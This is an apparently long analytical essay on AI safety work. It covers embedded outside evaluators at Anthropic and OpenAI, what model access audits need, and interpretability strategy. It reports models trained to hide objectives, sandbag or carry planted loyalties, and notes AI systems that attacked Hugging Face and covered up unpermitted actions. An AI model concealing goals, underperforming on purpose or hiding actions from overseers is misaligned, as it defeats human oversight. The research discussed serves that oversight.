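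Non-profits find it harder to attract staff because they cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company, but some people will move anyway. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, and gave his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He doubts that the public will demand restraint while it can't see what is happening inside the companies, and thinks a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing.

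Access to the models is the hardest problem, because no budget can buy weights that a company refuses to share. Companies also have a legitimate worry about security, since every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A government institute might protect weights better than a small non-profit. Whether outsiders need the weights of the largest models depends on the research, and experiments have begun to test this.

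### The charge of safety-washing

Critics who accuse companies of safety-washing don't have to show that anyone is lying. Their case has three steps:

1. Respected safety researchers make a company more attractive to recruits and more believable to regulators.
2. The company can therefore build stronger models sooner, or under weaker rules, than it otherwise could.
3. The added danger outweighs whatever the researchers find and fix.

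Some add that safety research can make models more marketable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

Anthropic's own account supports the claim about recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of the company's hires came because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei sees this as a way to improve the whole industry. But if some of those recruits join training teams, Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it build stronger models.

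The evidence about regulators is mixed, because Anthropic has used its credibility both to support regulation and to oppose some of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. Calvin objects that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. He also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that some of these episodes could have gone better, but pointed out that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version.

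It is much less clear that companies need this cover to scale up. OpenAI closed Superalignment in 2024 and Meta let its newly hired safety specialists go in 2026, and neither company visibly slowed down. If a respected safety team were essential to a company's growth, losing one should have hurt more. A critic could answer that OpenAI's remaining teams provided enough cover, but if so, one more resignation would make little difference.

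Nobody has measured whether the harm outweighs the benefit, and doing so would be very hard. The answer depends on what the company would have built without its careful staff and on how much danger their work prevented.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the related charge that companies warn of disaster to promote their products or win favourable rules. He points out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no stake are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't rebut the charge that researchers lend their companies cover, since sincere researchers probably make a company look safer than cynical ones would.

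In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement disputing Anthropic's reputation for safety. Bengio had written in October that none of the companies was prepared to build AI safely.

### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time, although the companies were asking them to.

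He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and focused on doing their own work safely.

The effect on the work if these people left would depend on how many went and who they were. If a few left, the company could replace them, perhaps with people who worry less. If most left within a few months, the company would probably keep training models with fewer people looking for faults, at least until public pressure or a shortage of skills forced it to change. After the 2024 departures, OpenAI kept most of the tasks but lost people who could argue for them full time.

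Leaving makes the most sense for a researcher whose replacement would do the job about as well and whose skills are scarce outside the companies. The most is lost when the person leaving is one of the two or three senior people who, at a company like Google DeepMind, pass a science team's findings on to the rest of the organisation. Bengio's letter does not distinguish between these cases, but the difference probably matters more than whether someone works on safety in general.

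A resignation can also serve as a public warning. Some employees who stay hope to give that warning later, when they see something worse. Critics reply that companies may show the most sensitive information only to senior staff, that an employee can usually raise the alarm only once, and that the right moment may never be obvious.

According to Benton, many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Amodei replies, more hopefully, that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a careful company can raise its rivals' standards. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

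Bengio is also offering his readers more than a job reviewing other people's models, because LawZero intends to build its own advanced AI that will be safe by design. Anthropic's founders proposed something similar in 2021, a new organisation with excellent researchers and a safer plan. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one pressure, but it may still face others if its models become powerful.

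### Outside evaluators who work inside

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a middle course in which each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

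Outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, which would have been too late to catch the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that such tests reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research stood to gain from embedding evaluators in companies, and later became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. There was also some evidence that embedding evaluators works. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

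Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started work, and also named the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in how tests can go wrong and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

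Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. It cannot veto their findings (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions and reveal which ones depended on redacted evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have an independent opinion, which is better than the company's own, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind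 it.

Accenture raises a different problem because it has more reason than METR to keep Anthropic happy. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude.

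OpenAI's November 16 agreements cover four assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praises the choice of assessors but concludes that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a commitment to the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and is too close to it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Working in Anthropic's offices is unlikely to weaken those ties. When the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's work after the 2008 crisis, people he interviewed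 described a similar problem, saying that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

Bank supervisors at least have legal authority, whereas METR has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it and can withdraw. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

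## Does the work need inside access to the largest models?

Putting outside evaluators in a company's offices is awkward, and a lot of research on models doesn't require it. Researchers can have some kinds of access without others, and many questions need only one or two. Anthropic's founding argument, that safety research needs frontier models and that access as a customer isn't enough, treats access as a single thing.

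### Four kinds of access

A researcher who has a model's weights and activations can test whether the model represents something it doesn't say, and whether that representation causes its behaviour. Other useful levels of access fall between a chat window and a full copy of the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes "grey-box" access, in which an evaluator sees some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gave each word. A company can offer this through an interface it controls, without handing over the weights.

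To find out which data led a model to learn a behaviour, and when it learned it, a researcher needs the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that engineers save during training. Downloading the weights provides neither. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the recipe for its training data. There are exceptions, such as Switzerland's national model, which a public consortium released with its data and training code. Most outsiders instead fine-tune an open-weight model on data they have chosen, which tells them little about pretraining.

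Anyone judging whether a model is safe to release, or to use inside the company, needs access to it before release and enough time to test it. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, whose classification puts the longest assessments at more than 20 working days. That much time lets evaluators design tests for the specific model and fix the ones that go wrong.

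Computing power limits how large a model a team can run and how often it can repeat an experiment. A university may be allowed to study a large open-weight model but unable to afford the computing power.

| Kind of access | Questions that need it | Closest substitute for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Does the model represent something it doesn't say? Does that cause its behaviour? | Open-weight models |
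| Training data and checkpoints | Which data taught the behaviour, and when did it appear? | A few fully open models; fine-tuning on known data |
| Unreleased models | Is this model safe to release or to use internally? | Tests by invitation |
| Computing power | Does a finding hold in larger models and over many runs? | Shared services; tools that companies release |

Many questions about what a model does, such as how often it flatters users, need only the public interface. Until recently, outside evaluators of closed models had little more than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that they rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation. Embedded evaluators should now get more, but companies still decide how much. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven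 agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

### The blind audit of 2025

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the most direct test so far of how much inside access helps. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers in post-training, even when that was worse for the user. They taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented for the study, such as favoring chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong and Python variable names in a style that Python programmers usually avoid. Then they trained it to hide this objective when asked about it. The work took several months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers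 forced Claude to become deceptive*.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could use its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests through a programming interface, as a customer would, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described audits of this kind as a few days' work for a team.

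Anthropic's researchers described two techniques that helped to expose the objective. The first was to make the model write the user's next message, because it had been trained to conceal the objective only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that when writing as the user, the model would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". The second was to use sparse autoencoders to find features linked to the objective, which became active even during innocent requests.

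The game showed that a model can hide an objective from people who have only a public interface, and that people with more access can still find it. It is weak evidence about how much the access helped, because if access made no difference and one of the four teams happened to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The three successful teams had both weights and training data, so the result does not show which of these mattered. Since the model did have a hidden objective, the game could not measure how often auditors would report one in a model that had none.

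Repeating the game is difficult because people can't play again once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents playing it instead. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning, which suggests that they would have helped the fourth human team, which had neither. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so their success rate may be inflated.

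### Later audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger set of tests, makes looking inside the model seem less valuable. The researchers built 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most had learned not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each variant 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

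| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that had the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that chose how the target's answers began | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering was the only method in this table that needed access to activations, and it did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Other white-box tools did better. On the models easiest to audit, the white-box tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession they lowered it by about four percentage points.

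One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with a helper model that chose how answers began.

These results contradict the 2025 game less than they seem to. The most successful tools did not read activations, but they needed control over the exact text the model receives. Anyone who downloads a model has that control, but a customer of a closed model usually doesn't. The agent also couldn't search the training data, and that access may have been the more useful part of what the successful human teams received.

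In another test, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read a model's answer and predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter its behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did not improve the predictions. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the model wasn't hiding anything, so the tools might do better on deception. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by experiment.

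Access to internals doesn't guarantee success either. AISI and the research group FAR.AI gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately did badly on ability tests while the others were harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors, who could inspect activations, classified only one model correctly in 160 person-hours. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

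Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back, although it sometimes improved models that had not been. This was also a single game with one team of auditors, so its numbers warrant as much caution as those from 2025.

Some hidden behaviours seem nearly impossible to find from outside without a strong hint. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a 2026 study of open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights, tested five black-box techniques. None detected a planted loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model served.

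### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tried to measure how far other resources can replace access. They trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from a model, to detect lies told by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score s than a randomly chosen honest reply:

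AUROC = P(s(lie) > s(honest reply))

A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Probes given 3,000 example conversations but no activations averaged 0.90. Those given 100 examples and the activations from one layer averaged 0.92, and those given 3,000 examples and the activations reached 0.98. Adding more layers made almost no difference. An auditor without access to the model's internals could therefore come close to the 0.92 score by collecting 30 times as many examples.

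However, the probes had learned mostly about one kind of lie. On kinds they had not seen in training, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. On one of these, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, access to activations made the probe slightly worse.

Other tasks gave different results. To estimate whether a classifier treats two groups differently, an auditor gained much more from extra queries than from looking inside the model. But when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, a probe given only the model's decisions did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Those experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers won't apply to language models. The results still suggest that auditors need access to internals most when they can't trust the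 company to report outputs honestly.

### Tools that companies release

Companies have made some of this research much cheaper for outsiders. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of every model, tools that follow features across several layers, and tools for the chat versions of the models.

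Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights to make these tools, according to *Gemma Scope 2*. That is at least 37 times as many weights as in the largest model the tools cover. Few universities could afford to do this, but they can now use the finished tools instead.

But outsiders get only the tools a company decides to make, for models it is willing to release. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had already given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority by the time outsiders received the best version of the method.

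Open-weight models are good enough for some of the companies' own research too. In Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, researchers including some from the company's fellowship programme used several open-weight models to study how models keep or lose their usual character. The 56 models from *AuditBench* and those from the AISI game are also public, so anyone with enough computing power can try a new auditing method on them.

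### Whether findings carry over to larger models

Work on smaller models is a good substitute only if its findings hold in larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues reported a finding that did. They trained two open-weight models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, although the training included no such hints. The larger model has about 50 times as many weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, so the difference in computation is much smaller.

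The clearest failure is the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic's agents found on small models. It made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports. Size may not be the only reason, since Sonnet 4 was also trained with a different system.

The way the researchers moved each finding to a larger model may explain part of the difference. Karvonen's group trained each model afresh on data about its own behaviour. Anthropic's agents had spent 800 hours searching for what worked best on one pair of models, with half a billion and four billion weights. If this is right, outsiders should trust a result from a small model more when the procedure is simple and they have repeated it on several models.

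Findings can also fail to carry over between models of similar size. Goyal and colleagues could detect lies from the text of the replies alone with an AUROC of 0.91 in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, but only 0.78 in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Emergent misalignment, which outsiders discovered, also varies a lot between models. Access to the particular model being studied is therefore more important than access to the largest one.

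### How far open-weight models close the gap

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

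The gap is wider in some areas that matter for safety. In October, Barry found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking and related skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

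A delay of this size matters fairly little for research into how models work in general. OpenAI took about four months after the discovery of emergent misalignment to explain part of it, roughly as long as open-weight models now take to catch up. The founding argument still holds for interpretability research on closed models, but a researcher who wants to understand language models no longer has to work for a company that builds frontier models.

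An open-weight model is a poor substitute when researchers want to judge a particular model. One with scores similar to those of the models that attacked Hugging Face would have come out too late for tests on it to give any warning, and it might have behaved differently. An open-weight model can also match Claude Sonnet 4.5 on benchmarks without having learned to recognise the same alignment tests. All these estimates of the gap also leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

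Outside interpretability researchers also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban between July and September 2026 and decided against it. If companies stopped releasing the best open-weight models, these researchers would soon be studying models well behind the frontier.

Training records are the hardest thing for outsiders to replace, because even the strongest open-weight models usually come without them. These records might show where a behaviour came from, and searching the training data was important for winning the auditing game. A company could show its records to embedded evaluators who aren't its employees. But the records reveal how the company makes its models, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep them secret.

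## Should the teams seek full explanations or near-term uses?

Interpretability teams disagree about how completely they need to understand a model's internals. Some researchers want to explain everything a network does, while others would settle for partial knowledge that helps with a current problem. Google DeepMind's team moved from the first aim to the second in 2025, and Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026.

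### Taking a network apart

Researchers often call the ambitious aim reverse engineering, which Lindsey describes as dividing a network into components that a person can understand, then working out how those components interact to produce behaviour. The circuits work of 2020 did this for small parts of a vision network. Researchers hoped to do it for nearly all of a large language model.

Deception is one reason to want a full explanation of a model. A model that hides its aims will behave well whenever it suspects a test, so good test results are weak evidence of honesty. A tool that recognises some deceptive patterns in the activations helps, but the model might deceive in a way the tool doesn't cover. To conclude that there is no deception, researchers need an account of the model without large gaps. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls the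 hope of understanding a model so fully that "we can say for sure there's no deception there". Amodei likewise wanted to understand the inner workings of AI before models reached "an overwhelming level of power".

Attempts at full explanation have left large gaps. Single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. But an autoencoder's rebuilt activation always differs from the original, and nobody has explained the missing part. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when researchers replaced a single layer's activations in a language model with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying whole circuits would mean replacing activations at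 several layers at once.

A close reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### A test against a simpler method

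In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Their team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without a good way to tell whether they were useful. So they chose a practical task, detecting users who ask for something harmful, and compared SAEs with a linear probe, which needs much less compute.

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single score:

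s = w·x + b

To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in w and adds up the results. It then adds the constant b and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Suppose w = (2, −1), b = −3 and the threshold is 0. An activation of (3, 2) scores 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, so the probe flags the prompt, while an activation of (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so it doesn't. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers set w and b by training the probe on labelled examples.

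The same formula works on an autoencoder's features if f replaces x. Researchers can also force all but a few weights to zero and see which concepts the probe relies on. Smith and colleagues expected a probe like this to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

They used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they quoted a dangerous request but asked only for its word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training prompts. The scores below are AUROCs, on which 1 is perfect.

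| What the probe could use | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| The activation as rebuilt by the SAE | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

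The last row suggests that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent that was in the model. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the difference on new prompts only to 0.039.

The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. One of the SAE features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat any question as safe. The team corrected the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from the correction the SAE had prompted. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found flaws of this kind with simpler methods.

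The linear probe was nearly perfect, so the task also left SAEs almost no room to improve on it. The result is better evidence that a probe that needs little compute can be good enough than that SAEs are useless. Smith and colleagues said that the result alone would not have changed their direction. They were more worried that other groups had also reported failures, in steering and in removing knowledge from models, and that clear successes were rare. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes the same pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

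SAEs kept one important advantage over probes, which can only detect things that people have already labelled. An SAE can turn up a concept that nobody was looking for, such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o, and Smith and colleagues kept SAEs for that kind of exploration.

### The pragmatic approach

By December 2025 DeepMind's team had generalised this lesson. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal, because that still seemed far out of reach, while very incomplete knowledge had already been useful. Models had also become capable enough to show some of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, who could now test their ideas on real cases. Since AGI might arrive fairly soon, the team wanted work that would be ready in time.

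Nanda's main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness. He said attempts at near-complete understanding had not helped with it. Anthropic's researchers had found the direction they subtracted simply by comparing the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user.

The new approach depends on proxy tasks. Researchers start with a goal they can't test yet, such as stopping future models from believing they are being tested. They then choose an objective task on today's models that should track progress towards it. A task is a good proxy if succeeding at it would persuade them that they were closer to the goal. The team's early work on SAEs didn't meet this standard. Its researchers could measure how much the reconstruction error fell, but they didn't know how small it had to be or what reducing it would allow them to do.

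Proxy tasks can mislead as well. A lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without serving the goal. It also counts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as Anthropic's game of finding a hidden objective or any prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

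Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach, within limits. They should start with something likely to matter for several reasons, such as the training transcripts of a frontier model, and set a time limit in advance. When the time is up, they look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he uses such tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful during the research. The team thought his group had good reasons for working this way but doubted that they applied to most researchers.

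Members of the team disagreed about how much undirected research to do. They accepted that it might produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should continue it, but they thought too many people chose it because it was enjoyable. Staffing estimates for 2025 fit this view. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse engineering, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. These figures are rough, and the term "pragmatic interpretability" was new.

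### In defence of the ambitious aim

The reader of DeepMind's post who objected to planning research around its impact argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader answered that nearly all progress comes from modest steps, which could also greatly reduce the risks from AI. The examples are also selective, because they leave out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere, and the DeepMind team can't tell beforehand which ideas will turn out to be great.

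*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that judging interpretability research by practical scores drives out work aimed at understanding. The research is expensive but must compete with cheaper black-box methods, so the projects that survive are the ones that meet the practical target, whether or not they explain anything. The critique's example is Anthropic's tool for turning activations into English. Users can't trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had.

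These weaknesses are real, but the critique's conclusion that the tool also fails in practice goes too far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

One defence of seeking full explanations is that researchers gave up on them because they misunderstood neural networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata published in October 2026, disputes the theory that led to SAEs. That theory, superposition, holds that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata helped establish it. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in a vision network where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature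 there for later use. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination back out.

He retrained the vision network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He could now easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, where he had once found almost none that were interpretable. He then looked at Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. He does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. When a neuron seems to have unrelated functions, it has often just expanded what it detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In 2023, a project he had started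 at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

If Cammarata is right, DeepMind's results are evidence against SAEs but only weak evidence against the ambitious aim itself, because researchers could study neurons directly. But he presents this as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. He also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Even if all his estimates are correct, reverse engineering a model would also require explaining how over a million neurons interact. The few per cent he doesn't understand could also contain the behaviour that someone wants to rule out.

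People can also see meaning where there is none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. A good check on Cammarata's estimate would be to mix in neurons from an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B without telling the raters which were which. Pragmatic researchers need such controls just as much.

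### Anthropic's new priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was focusing more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities had been shifting for about a year. The team had found it hard to fully explain a model's mechanisms, while methods for translating activations into text were working well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

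One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Besides the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers have a greater need for monitors that read a model's activations when the model writes down less.

Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability is well suited to helping investigators learn what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. The team also wants to predict how planned training will affect a model's alignment.

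Anthropic's team will continue to do basic science on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere. It now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction, so it doesn't have to begin with the smallest components.

Teams are also still developing new methods. In October Anthropic described an improvement to its "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The lens uses Jacobians, tables that record how a small change in each number at one point in a network would affect the numbers at a later point. The original version averages these tables over many positions in a text, including some that add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It better reveals the intermediate steps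 in a model's reasoning but doesn't explain every component that produces them.

### What a shorter horizon gains and risks

Eighteen months is still long enough for a substantial research project, and far longer than the two weeks DeepMind's team allows for a first check on an idea.

The main advantage of seeking near-term uses is that a team finds out sooner when it is wrong. DeepMind's researchers felt they learned little from their first six months of work on SAEs, and much more once they compared SAEs with other tools on real tasks. The company also gets the findings while it still uses the models they describe. Some of the resulting tools take little enough compute to use widely, such as the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which detect in real time when a model is cheating for a higher reward. A team that supplies such tools may also be harder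 to close than one whose results are years away.

Monitors mostly find the kinds of problem that someone has already thought of. A company could build dozens of good probes and still not know what they miss, and this worry made full explanation attractive. Tools that describe activations in ordinary language can find a wider range of problems, but without basic research it is hard to know when their descriptions are accurate.

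Basic science could also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. An incident investigation will nearly always seem more urgent than a question that might take three years to answer, and incidents will probably become more common as models do more. A company could reserve a fixed share of staff and computing power for long projects. However, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team and still closed the team within a year.

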